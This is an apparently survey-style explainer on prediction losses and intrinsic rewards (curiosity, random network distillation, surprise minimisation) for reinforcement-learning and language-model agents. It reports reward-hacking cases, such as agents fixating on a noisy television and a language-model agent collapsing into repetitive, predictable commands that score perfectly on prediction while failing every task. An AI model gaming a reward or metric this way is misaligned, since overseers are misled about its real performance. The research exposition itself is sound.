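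*TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) alternates between policy updates and prediction updates on the same weights, and reports similar gains for a model of the same size. Its GRPO baselines and their standard deviations match those in *ENVRL* to the decimal, so the two papers probably share one set of baseline results. A separate group's GRPO run reached 60.6% on WebShop, about 4 points higher than the shared baseline, which suggests that part of the reported gains could depend on the baseline.

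*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that adding ordinary cross-entropy lowered the agent's success rate on WebShop to 57.2%, below that of GRPO alone. Shop pages are full of product codes that no model could predict. If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, the cross-entropy gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p, which is close to its maximum for an unpredictable code. Lu and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a loss of 1 − p, whose gradient has size p × (1 − p). At p = 0.01, this is a hundred times smaller. They also ignored tokens to which the model already gave a probability above 0.2. With these changes, success rose to 68.6%.

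Cross-entropy's failure in the shop doesn't contradict its success in the terminal, because the weights differed. Lu and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 minus the group's average return as a fraction of the maximum, so it starts close to 1 when the agent mostly fails. ECHO used about a twentieth of that starting weight, and its results worsened at 0.1. Cross-entropy might have done better in the shop at a lower weight.

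Lu and colleagues also tested whether any dense loss would help. Success on WebShop was 61.2% when they shuffled the observations so that actions no longer matched their results, and 60.8% when they used random tokens as targets, both close to GRPO's 60.6%. Most of the gain therefore depended on learning which results follow from which actions. The largest gain was in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, whose success rate rose from 4.0% under GRPO to 62.2% with prediction added. Prediction apparently kept the model learning until its first successes provided a signal for the policy gradient.

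Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, go further and choose which parts of an observation to predict. They show the model one sentence or one block of a page at a time, measure how probable each makes the agent's actual next response, and use only the parts that make it most probable as targets. They found ECHO's prediction of full observations unstable in some settings and sometimes worse than reinforcement learning alone. They were promoting a rival method, but their finding fits the trouble Lu and colleagues had with product codes. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) likewise argues that predicting well and deciding well are different objectives, and trains the agent on its own account of what it believes and still needs to find out.

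*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends excluding every tool result from the loss when a model learns from example transcripts, because a model that learns to write these results may invent them instead of calling the tool. Reinforcement learning offers some protection, since an agent that makes up a test result still fails the real test. The warning applies to language models in particular because their predictions and actions, unlike those of game-playing agents, are both text from the same output layer.

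### Training on prediction alone

Shrivastava and colleagues took their strongest 8B model after ECHO training, switched off the GRPO term, and continued training for 100 steps. The model still issued commands and read the replies, but training adjusted its weights only to predict those replies. If a prediction loss gives actions no credit, one might expect training on it alone to leave task success unchanged.

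Success on the held-out tasks rose by 3.8 percentage points. On three less familiar sets of tasks, the model often kept issuing malformed commands and got stuck in unproductive loops, so Shrivastava and colleagues trained only on attempts in which every command was well formed. Success then rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python scripting tasks, where it had started at about 11%, and by 5.2 points on an internal set of terminal tasks. Success fell by 3.9 points on OpenThoughts-TBLite, a benchmark for small models.

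These figures are the best changes seen during the extra training, so they overstate the gains. The uncertainty on a set of 100 tasks is about 2.5 points. The improvement on Python tasks is unlikely to be noise, but the smaller changes, including the decline, are less certain.

Predicting the replies could not have rewarded any choice of command, because the loss treated the commands as fixed and no gradient passed through the choice of their tokens. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that any improvement must be indirect, through changes to the internal states from which the model produces later commands. Such changes are hard to avoid in a language model, because it predicts a reply using features that it computed while reading the command. The prediction gradient changes the weights that compute those features, and the same weights help to set the probability of each token in the next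 command.

Predicting terminal output may also help more directly, because the output often contains the kind of text that an agent has to write, such as code, file names and paths. Learning to predict the contents of a Python file also trains a model to write one. This is an inference, but it would explain why Python tasks gained most. Shrivastava and colleagues offer a related explanation, that errors and printed values in Python point directly to what the agent should change, whereas tasks in TBLite depend more on files and processes that the output doesn't show.

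Neither route ensures that the effect is good. In the earlier example of an agent with a single shared weight, training the guess could make a room more or less likely, depending on how the network was wired. These side effects often help, but the loss doesn't measure whether they do, so it is unsurprising that success rises on some task sets and falls on another. The filter for well-formed commands is a partial check that keeps the model from learning mainly about its own mistakes. It doesn't reward those commands, because the loss still covers only the replies.

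### How a loss could lead to predictable output

The collapse at λ = 0.2 looks more like steering, since the agent ended up issuing commands whose output was easy to predict. Shared weights and self-generated data could together produce this result without any action receiving credit. The explanation that follows is an inference that ECHO's experiments do not test.

The prediction loss has almost no gradient where output is easy to predict, so it hardly changes the action probabilities there. The policy also generates its own training data, so an agent that drifts towards commands with predictable output tends to keep using them.

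A toy model shows how strong this effect can be. An agent repeatedly chooses between a varied command, whose output changes, and a dull command, which prints a line the agent has already learned to predict. It chooses the dull command with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where the logit z is a whole number from −5 to 5. Each run of the varied command moves z up or down by one with equal probability, but z stays where it is if the move would take it out of range. Running the dull command leaves z unchanged.

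On average, no update favours either command. But the agent runs the varied command half the time at z = 0 and only about once in 149 commands at z = 5, so z stays high far longer than it stays low. Over a long run, the agent issues the dull command more than 95% of the time. If it instead received minus the prediction error as a reward, the updates themselves would favour the dull command, and z would tend to rise from any starting point below the top.

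In a real run, an agent that starts to neglect useful commands fails more often, and the policy gradient from the task reward favours the attempts that still succeed. This correction can outweigh the effect of the predictive loss when λ is small. If λ is large, the agent may drift so far that every attempt in a group fails. GRPO's gradient is then zero because the rewards are all equal, and the predictive loss adds little gradient because the output is already predictable.

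Another possible cause is that the prediction gradient changes the shared features in a way that happens to favour dull commands, without any feedback through the data. Training with the same λ on replies from another model's recorded attempts would help to tell the two causes apart, because the agent's drift towards dull commands would then no longer make its prediction gradients smaller.

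## Rewards computed from prediction error

Some developers compute the prediction error after each action and use it as an intrinsic reward. Unlike an auxiliary loss, this makes the action's reward depend on how predictable its result was. Rewarding larger errors tends to send the agent where its predictor fails, and researchers call this curiosity. In surprise minimisation, smaller errors receive more reward, so the agent tends to stay in familiar situations. The predictor itself still trains on an ordinary loss in both designs.

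### Curiosity

Curiosity is meant to help an agent explore. If the only reward in a maze is nine rooms away, an agent that wanders at random may never find it. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors, since a predictor should make its largest errors in places the agent hasn't seen. Such an agent could get stuck where its observations are random, because it would keep being rewarded for errors there. In a second proposal that year, he rewarded reductions in error instead, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues recount in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021).

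*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* revived the original idea with its Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). An agent that had to predict every pixel would stay curious about leaves moving in a breeze, which don't matter to it. ICM therefore predicts features of the screen. An encoder turns each screen s into features φ(s), and an inverse-dynamics model infers the agent's actions from them. The inverse model's loss trains the encoder. Leaves don't help to identify the action, so training does not push the encoder to represent them. A forward model then predicts the next screen's features from the current features and the action, and the reward is

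r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) the features of the screen that followed, and η a scaling factor.

The whole agent minimises −λ × (expected total reward) + (1 − β) × (inverse loss) + β × (forward loss). The forward model's error appears twice in this sum, apart from scaling, with a negative sign in the reward term and a positive sign in the forward loss. The two don't cancel because they train different weights.

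An A3C agent with ICM always reached the goal on a nine-room Doom map with a single reward about 270 steps away, while an A3C agent without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the ICM agent succeeded in 66% of runs, though there were only three runs per method. Replacing 40% of the image with white noise did not hurt ICM, but it badly hurt a version that predicted pixels. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained only on curiosity completed over 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies.

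*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. With inverse-dynamics features, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. They also learned to avoid dying, although they received no signal that a game had ended. Death returned them to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often raises scores because designers build games in which players who look for new things also make progress. In a few games where this didn't hold, curious agents did worse than random play.

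### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep watching a television showing static indefinitely. Even a perfect model can't predict the next frame, so the agent keeps getting reward. The two-room agent rewarded for error drifted to the coin for the same reason.

ICM's features filter out noise that the agent can't affect, but they help less when the agent's own actions cause the noise. Burda and colleagues put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. To recognise this action, the inverse model must compare the images before and after it, so the features are likely to carry information about what is on the screen. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time, whereas agents with only the task reward never found it. With the television, learning slowed drastically, though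 some curious agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which computes the reward from a prediction problem with no randomness in it. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers, and the reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. The right answer depends only on the screen, so in principle the second network can learn it exactly. It makes large errors on unfamiliar screens and small errors on screens like those it has trained on.

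"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" compares RND with an otherwise identical agent that predicted random features of the next screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 400 for the other agent, 2,497 for PPO without any bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The other agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, an unplanned case of the noisy-television problem. The test setup sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent standing in a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next.

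RND did not outperform PPO in Pitfall!, where neither found any positive reward, or in Solaris, where the two scored about the same. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) names two drawbacks of RND: it depends on how the random network is initialised, and its bonus fades as the second network learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes sampling the target network's outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

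RND rewards the agent for seeing something unusual, whether or not the agent could have predicted it. Its predictor receives the same screen as the network whose output it is trained to match, so it doesn't forecast anything.

### Separating ignorance from noise

Schmidhuber's second proposal, now called learning progress, sets the reward equal to the reduction in error. In the coin room, a guess of 0.5 already has the lowest possible average error, so further visits give no reward on average. In the room with the wall, moving the guess from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.0625, which gives a reward of 0.1875. The total reward from visits there can never exceed the initial error of 0.25.

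But progress is hard to measure. Suppose the coin lands heads and the guess moves from 0.5 to 0.6. The error on heads falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress, but the average error on new flips rises from 0.25 to 0.26. A reliable measure needs fresh data or a comparison model, and Burda and colleagues describe such methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis et al., 2026) uses a comparison model, measuring the current model's error against that of a slowly updated reference model.

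Another remedy, used in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), is to train several forward models and use the variance of their predictions as the reward. Their predictions differ in places where the models have had little training. In the coin room, the models all come to predict 0.5, so the variance falls to zero even though each of them keeps making errors. The main drawback is having to train several models.

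A single network can instead estimate how much of the error is noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train one to predict both the next observation and the variance around that prediction. The reward is

r = squared error − η × predicted variance

averaged over the parts of the observation, where η now sets the weight on the variance. For the coin, both terms are 0.25, so with η = 1 nothing is left. The network can't simply declare everything to be noise, because its loss is the squared error divided by twice the variance, plus half the variance's logarithm. The logarithm penalises large variances.

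In a test with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor kept producing larger rewards for the random pairs, while the new method came to reward both kinds of pair equally. In small grid worlds with a television the agent could operate, agents with ordinary curiosity stalled, while those using the new method kept exploring.

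However, subtracting the predicted variance can remove the reward for studying something learnable. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, whatever the cause of that error, so when a predictor learns slowly, its variance estimate can rise to match the error. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) instead rewards the change that an observation makes to the agent's beliefs about hidden variables. In its maze experiments, agents with this reward resisted noise, while agents rewarded for error were distracted by it.

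### Surprise minimisation

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the sign. Their agent's reward for reaching state s is

r = log p(s)

where p is a probability distribution fitted to the states visited so far in the current episode. This is the negative of the surprise. The agent refits p after every step and normally starts afresh in each episode. The policy receives the parameters of p as an input, so it can learn to take actions now that will make later states more probable.

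This reward measures familiarity more than predictability, because p(s) doesn't depend on the previous state or the action. An hour hand that jumps from one hour to the next is perfectly predictable, but each of its 12 positions has probability 1/12 under p. An agent watching it receives a reward of log(1/12), or about −2.5, per step, while an agent watching a stopped clock receives 0.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that are disrupted unless the agent acts. In Tetris, blocks keep falling, and a growing pile produces boards the agent hasn't seen before. Clearing rows brings back familiar boards. After training, the surprise-minimising agent played without dying and did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Agents trained with the curiosity rewards ICM and RND built more and more varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. In Doom, the surprise-minimising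 agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained to minimise surprise learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while humanoids trained with curiosity rewards jumped off.

In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for rarely visited states, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later. The two rewards were compatible because the bonus is based on visits over the whole of training, while SMiRL measures surprise within an episode.

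Berseth and colleagues also estimated where their method, SMiRL, would work by comparing the entropy of the states visited under different policies. In Tetris, SMiRL reduced entropy by 11.9 relative to random play, while RND raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL reduced entropy by 2.9 and RND raised it by 17.2. They therefore expect SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games, where random play already keeps the agent among familiar states.

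### Opposed and aligned training

The curious policy learns to raise the prediction error that its predictor learns to lower, so the two parts of the agent have opposing objectives. With a surprise-minimising policy, both parts learn to lower the error.

For example, suppose an agent can visit a white room or a grey room, neither of which ever changes. It has visited the white room six times and the grey room four times in the current episode. If each visit cuts the squared error for that room to a quarter, the error is 16 times larger in the grey room. A curious agent therefore gets more reward there, so its visits tend to even out. Under SMiRL, the reward is log 0.6 = −0.51 in the white room and log 0.4 = −0.92 in the grey room. The agent gets more reward by returning to the white room, which makes that room still more familiar. A chance imbalance early in the episode can determine which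 room it settles in.

Both agents' actions affect what they observe, and training reinforces the actions that lead to reward. This gives the surprise-minimising agent an incentive to make the world match its predictions, and the curious agent an incentive to find or cause events that its predictor gets wrong. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent that can produce randomness itself can collect reward without making progress.

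### The dark room

An agent that only minimizes surprise might do best in a dark, silent room. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raises this objection to the free-energy principle, a theory that living things act to keep their surprise low. If that were the aim, he writes, "you would stay in a dark room and never come out" (quoted in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*). The objection applies directly to SMiRL, which avoids the problem by using environments that keep disturbing the agent. Wang later observed a version of the dark-room problem in language-model agents.

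Karl Friston, who developed the principle, replied with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark in 2012 that organisms have expectations that a dark room violates. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes two quantities. H[S] is the entropy of the states an agent encounters, which a dark room makes very small. H[S|m] is the long-term surprise of those states under a model m. An animal's model includes expectations from evolution or experience, such as being fed and hydrated, so starving in the dark would be very surprising even if little happened there.

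Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and a sunlit field 50%. Darkness then has a surprise of 4.6 at every moment and the field 0.69, so the animal does better to leave the dark, however long it has been there. Under SMiRL, by contrast, an agent that had made 100 observations, the last 99 of them dark, would give darkness a probability of 99%, and the surprise of darkness would have fallen to 0.01.

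The reply therefore adds a standard that the agent's recent experience can't easily overwrite, because a model that learned from whatever the agent saw would come to expect the dark, and the problem would return. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes explicit that minimising free energy without preferences only fits the model to the world. An agent with preferences acts to bring about the observations it expects, and a bat might expect a dark room where a human would not. Active inference writes these expectations as probability distributions, which do much of what a reward function does elsewhere.

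SMiRL can use part of this answer. When Berseth and colleagues initialized p with examples of a chosen Tetris board, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble that board. Initializing p with eight recordings of walking helped a humanoid that also received a task reward learn faster and fall less. But the agent keeps adding its own states to p, so a long enough stay in the dark could outweigh the initial examples.

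### Rewards that change direction

A designer who doesn't know whether an environment is too quiet or too chaotic may not know which sign to give the reward. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, describe two methods that switch between the signs. S-Adapt chooses a sign for each episode, using a rule that balances trying both with repeating what worked. Mixture of Surprises trains a separate component for each sign and alternates between them on a fixed schedule.

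Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a single reward instead:

reward = information gain − λ × expected randomness of the next state

Information gain is the uncertainty about the next state minus the part that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked. Flipping a coin known to be fair has one bit of uncertainty, all of which would remain, so the information gain is zero and the reward is −λ. An unopened box that is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball also has one bit of uncertainty, but opening it removes that uncertainty, so the reward is 1. The agent explores while there is something to learn and afterwards prefers places with little randomness.

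The implemented agent uses a simpler stand-in for information gain. The first candidate was disagreement among several value estimates, but the estimates converged until their variance was only about 10⁻⁷. The agent instead receives a bonus that shrinks as it repeats an action in a situation. This bonus rewards rarity, which is only a rough guide to how much an agent can learn. The proposal also does not solve the dark room problem once the agent has finished exploring, because a room in which nothing happens carries no penalty.

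Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks a broader question, which is how an agent could choose its own goals. He calls a rule for doing this a subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own state. His example uses reward prediction errors, which measure how much better or worse things went than the agent expected:

δ = R + γ × V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Here R is the reward, V̂ is the agent's estimate of a situation's value, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent picks goals by the discounted sum of these errors that it expects. In that sum, every estimate except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave

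expected prediction error = V − V̂

where V is the true value at the start. Ignoring discounting, a goal that the agent reaches 90% of the time and expects to reach 90% of the time scores 0. So does one that it knows to be impossible. A goal that it could reach half the time but expects to reach only 20% of the time scores 0.3. The agent therefore loses interest in goals it has mastered and moves on to ones that would go better than it expects.

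Keeping the sign of the error also prevents noise from being rewarding on average. If a coin flip gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, an agent that expects 0.5 has errors of +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. An agent rewarded for the size of its errors would receive 0.5 on every flip. Gershman adds that such an agent may spend time in unpleasant situations because they are worse than expected.

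His proposal is not yet a working algorithm. To choose well, an agent has to anticipate where its estimates are too low, but if it knew that exactly, it could correct them. The formula also treats the estimates as fixed or slowly changing while the agent pursues a goal.

### Error, knowledge or neither

Plain curiosity rewards an agent for prediction error. The agent can gain knowledge this way, because the predictor trains on whatever the policy finds. But the agent can also keep receiving reward when there is nothing left to learn, for example by watching a television that shows unpredictable random noise. How much knowledge an agent gains has to be measured by experiment.

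Zarifis and colleagues tested rewards based on prediction error with simulated robot arms. A vision model learned to compress and reconstruct camera images, and a world model learned to predict the next compressed image from the robot's action. They then tested the vision model on 3,000 new images. Its reconstruction error was 26% higher when the arms had moved randomly than when the policy had been rewarded for reconstruction error. Adding the world model's error to the reward cut the reconstruction error by a further 6.8%. An adjusted version of that reward, which counted only errors above a learned baseline, cut it by 14.5%. The adjustment was meant to reduce a bias towards large movements, which tend to produce large errors whether or not they are informative.

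The robots' curiosity improved what the vision model learned, but noise can still produce a positive adjusted reward. This reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the error to the baseline, or zero if the logarithm is negative. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the predictor correctly guesses 0.9. Its error is 0.01 on heads and 0.81 on tails, with an average of 0.09. If the baseline equals this average, the reward is zero for heads and log 9, about 2.2, for tails. The agent therefore still receives an average reward of 0.22 per flip after it has learned everything about the coin.

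A policy trained with a prediction-error reward might not pursue error or knowledge. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, a policy trained by curiosity on Mario's first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. The policy saw the screen but not the prediction error, so habits such as moving forward and dodging enemies could explain the result. After another 1.5 million steps of curiosity training on the third level, the distance fell to 97.5. The researchers think the agent couldn't get past a difficult point, ran out of new things to see, and lost its earlier skill as the reward faded.

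The RND agent's behavior in Montezuma's Revenge looks more like seeking error. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably reach, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations remained rare in its experience because they were hard to reach and survive. But training was still rewarding the agent for these jumps, so they could equally have been a habit.

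If the two-room agent could use new information without further training, an experimenter could distinguish between the explanations. After curiosity had drawn the agent to room B, the experimenter could tell it that the coin was fair and was now in room A, and that the wall was now in room B. An agent seeking error would move to room A, an agent acting from habit would keep entering room B, and an agent seeking knowledge would have no reason to prefer either room.

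## One prediction signal tested as a reward and as a loss

In 2026, several groups rewarded language-model agents for correctly predicting what their environment would return. As in surprise minimisation, an agent could get a high reward by staying in a dark room, where little surprises it. Whether training pushes the agent towards such a room depends on whether its choice of action gets credit for the correct prediction, and the published methods differ on this.

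### Predicting the result of a given action

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a stage of prediction training, called RWML, before the usual training on task success. The model first plays through the training tasks, and each step becomes an example containing the history, the action and the observation that followed. Given the history and the action, the model reasons about them and predicts the next observation in writing. A separate network turns the predicted and real observations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 if they aren't. GRPO compares eight answers to the same example.

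Because the action is part of the question, GRPO changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and the prediction, so no action gets credit for having a predictable result. If the observation is unpredictable, all eight answers earn 0 and the example adds nothing to the policy gradient. RWML is therefore like rewarding a rain forecast for accuracy, because the observations are already recorded and the answer can't change them.

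Without any task reward, this prediction stage raised the ALFWorld success rate of a 7-billion-parameter (7B) Qwen2.5 model from 13.0% to 32.6%. Training on task success then raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for a model that skipped the prediction stage. On τ²-Bench, a simulated customer-service desk, an 8B model reached 43.7% with the prediction stage and 38.0% without it.

Yu and colleagues also trained the model on the same examples with a loss for reproducing the recorded observation word for word. Success on ALFWorld fell to 2.8%. Later task training brought it to 80.4%, about the same as task training alone. The reward did better than the loss here, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The loss version did no reasoning, and its loss depended on exact wording rather than meaning.

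RWML can also fail when its training data isn't filtered. Before training, Yu and colleagues discard most of the examples that a quickly trained predictor already gets right. When they skipped this filter, success on ALFWorld dropped to 2.9%. They attribute the drop to invalid commands, which made up 43.2% of the model's actions and so filled much of the training data. When the data came from scripted play, which contained no invalid commands, skipping the filter did not cause a large drop. RWML never rewards actions, so the failure must have come through the weights that prediction and action share.

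### Prediction that pays only with success

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, let the prediction reward reach the actions but make it depend on the task. After each action, the agent predicts one or more of the observations that will follow, and a text-matching score between 0 and 1 measures each prediction. The reward for the action is

task reward × (1 + prediction score)

where the prediction score adds up the scores for that action, with later observations counting for less. The researchers chose to multiply so that a failed attempt would earn nothing for its predictions.

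Suppose two attempts succeed with prediction scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and a third fails with a score of 1. If success is worth 1, their rewards are 1.9, 1.3 and 0. The agent can't gain by retreating to a dark room unless it can finish the task there. But if it can finish the task in two ways, it gets more reward for the one it predicts better.

With the prediction reward, a 1.5B model succeeded on 90.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 71.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 88.0% and 68.3% without it. The comparison has no error bars, so part of these gains could be noise. Success on ALFWorld fell to 75.6% when the agent had to predict further ahead, up to a fifth of the maximum episode length. Wang and colleagues suspect that long predictions distract the agent from planning and encourage guesses that exploit the reward.

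### One signal under standard GRPO

Yu Wang, an independent researcher outside the Role-Agent group, tried to vary only how a prediction signal enters training. The study, published in July 2026, lists 74 training runs, three of them unfinished. Most use ALFWorld or WebShop and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each standard run had 150 updates, with four attempts at each of eight tasks per update. This is about a quarter of the usual training for ALFWorld.

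At each step, the agent states where it will be, whether it will see any objects, and what state a container will be in. A program checks these statements against the next observation and computes a score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for step t is

0.1 × (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

and success at the end of an ALFWorld task earns 10. This looks safe, because the differences add up to the last score minus the first. Over a whole episode, prediction can therefore earn at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

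Under standard GRPO, training on this reward reduced all three models' success rates to zero. The 4B model reached a success rate of 34.4% after 25 updates but fell to zero by update 85. The 8B model peaked at 40.6% and reached zero by update 65, while the 1.7B model reached zero by update 30. All three ended with a prediction accuracy of 1.0 and episodes that lasted the full 50 steps. Wang had expected the 8B model to take the longest to reach zero, and suggests that it also learns to be predictable faster.

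Wang ran the collapsed 1.7B model for 12 more episodes to see how it behaved. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its commands were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy model. Someone who checked only predictions and command validity would have thought the collapsed model was the better agent.

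The reward also failed on WebShop. In a shop with 1,000 products, the 4B model ended with a success rate of 1.0%, against 60.4% for ordinary GRPO. In the full shop of 1.18 million products, its success rate was similar to that of ordinary GRPO for about 60 updates, then collapsed to 0.5%, against 29.2% for ordinary GRPO.

### Why a smaller weight does not help

An obvious remedy is to reduce the weight of 0.1, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, with total prediction scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the weight is λ, their rewards are λ times these scores. The average reward is 0.5λ and the standard deviation is 0.224λ, so the advantage of the first attempt is

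(0.2λ − 0.5λ) / 0.224λ = −1.34

The weight has cancelled. The four advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001.

If the last attempt also earns 10 for completing the task and λ is 0.1, the advantages become −0.582, −0.577, −0.573 and 1.73, so the differences in prediction among the failed attempts hardly matter. The prediction reward therefore dominates only on tasks where the agent always fails.

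If an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, all four attempts fail in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its groups. Training on these groups favours predictable actions. If those actions make success rarer, more groups fail completely and training favours predictable actions more strongly. Wang tracked the share of groups without a success in two runs, and in both it rose to 100% as the success rate fell to zero.

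Wang's software makes the effect stronger by normalising individual steps. It pools all the steps from the four attempts, up to 200 values. It then gives each step's normalised score to every token the agent wrote at that step, including the tokens that name the action. In a pool of n values, a normalised value can be as large as (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for 4 values but about 14 for 200. In failed groups, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 when the software did not divide by the standard deviation.

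Treating steps separately probably also explains why the limit of 0.1 per episode gives no protection. When the agent chooses an action, the previous prediction score is already fixed, so an action with a more predictable result earns a larger reward at that step. If the score rises from 0.5 to 1 and then returns to 0.5, the rewards are +0.05 and −0.05. They cancel over the episode, but each is applied only to the tokens of its own step.

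Wang tested weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 with the 4B model. The advantages in failed groups reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Larger groups did not prevent the collapse either. The success rate reached zero at update 135 with 8 attempts per group and at update 80 with 16.

The cancellation holds only while differences in prediction make up most of the spread in rewards. Invalid commands carry a penalty of 0.1, and normalisation can also amplify differences in that penalty. The test of three weights cannot separate the two effects. But the ordinary GRPO runs had the same penalty and did not collapse, so the failure must have required the prediction reward.

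### Removing the division

If GRPO subtracts the group's average but does not divide by its standard deviation, a small weight on the prediction reward keeps the reward's effect small. With this change, the reward became harmless, but there is no sign that it helped. Averaged over the last six checks of 32 games each, the 4B agent reached 51.6% with the prediction reward and 52.6% without it, while ordinary GRPO reached 49.5%. When Wang tested the final models on 140 games, the agent with the prediction reward reached 52.9% and the one without it 57.9%.

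The same change raised success in the small WebShop from 1.0% to 59.4%. WebShop gives partial scores, so failed attempts can still earn different rewards. The improvement therefore suggests that the all-fail groups in ALFWorld are only one way for a prediction reward to dominate the task reward. Wang's explanation is that task rewards sometimes vary too little within a group to outweigh the differences in prediction.

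Results from other methods fit this account. PPO, which uses a critic instead of groups, did not collapse with the prediction reward. Neither did RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing. GiGPO did collapse; it also compares actions that agents took in the same state, but it keeps the division.

Role-Agent builds on GiGPO and also divides by the spread. It probably avoids the failure because it multiplies the prediction reward by the task reward. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are zero, leaving no difference to amplify. If every attempt succeeds, differences in prediction can still be amplified, but every rewarded attempt has completed the task.

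Timing also mattered. When Wang reduced the weight to zero early, while performance was still improving, the agent avoided the collapse and had a success rate of 40.1%. A slower reduction didn't prevent the collapse. Wang also took an agent that had been failing for 70 updates and trained it for another 50 without the division. Its attempts still all failed and its predictions were all correct, so the rewards provided almost no signal for the policy gradient.

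One control replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that had the same spread. The agent couldn't influence this reward, but its success rate still dropped to 23.4%, though it did not get stuck at zero. Amplified noise can therefore harm an agent, but the complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can raise through its own behaviour.

### The same signal as a loss

Wang next trained the agent to write the correct predictions, using cross-entropy as an auxiliary loss with a weight of 0.1. GRPO still divided by the standard deviation. The table shows the 4B model's success rates in 140 ALFWorld games. Each seed sets a run's random choices, so runs with different seeds show how much results vary by chance.

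| Auxiliary target | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Correct predictions from other steps | 81.4% | 67.9% | not tested |
| Random words in the prediction format | 87.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | not tested | not tested |

The loss helped on average, but wrong or meaningless targets, which Wang calls placebos, helped at least as much as correct ones. Extra computation does not explain the gain, since more training on the same attempts without an added target gave 48.6% success. Random disturbance of the weights does not explain it either, since success was 43.2% in the smaller checks during training when Wang replaced the auxiliary gradient with noise of a similar size.

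The ranking of the placebos is less certain than the fact that they worked. In those smaller checks, training with shuffled predictions reached 48.9% with seed 96, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 51.6%. On games set in rooms the agents had not seen during training, the average gain from correct predictions shrank from 15.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

Wang concludes that the extra loss acts as a regulariser, meaning it constrains how the network changes without teaching it useful facts about the environment. The experiments do not show how the loss constrains the network. Wang also suggests the same effect could explain much of the benefit of other predictive losses, such as ECHO's.

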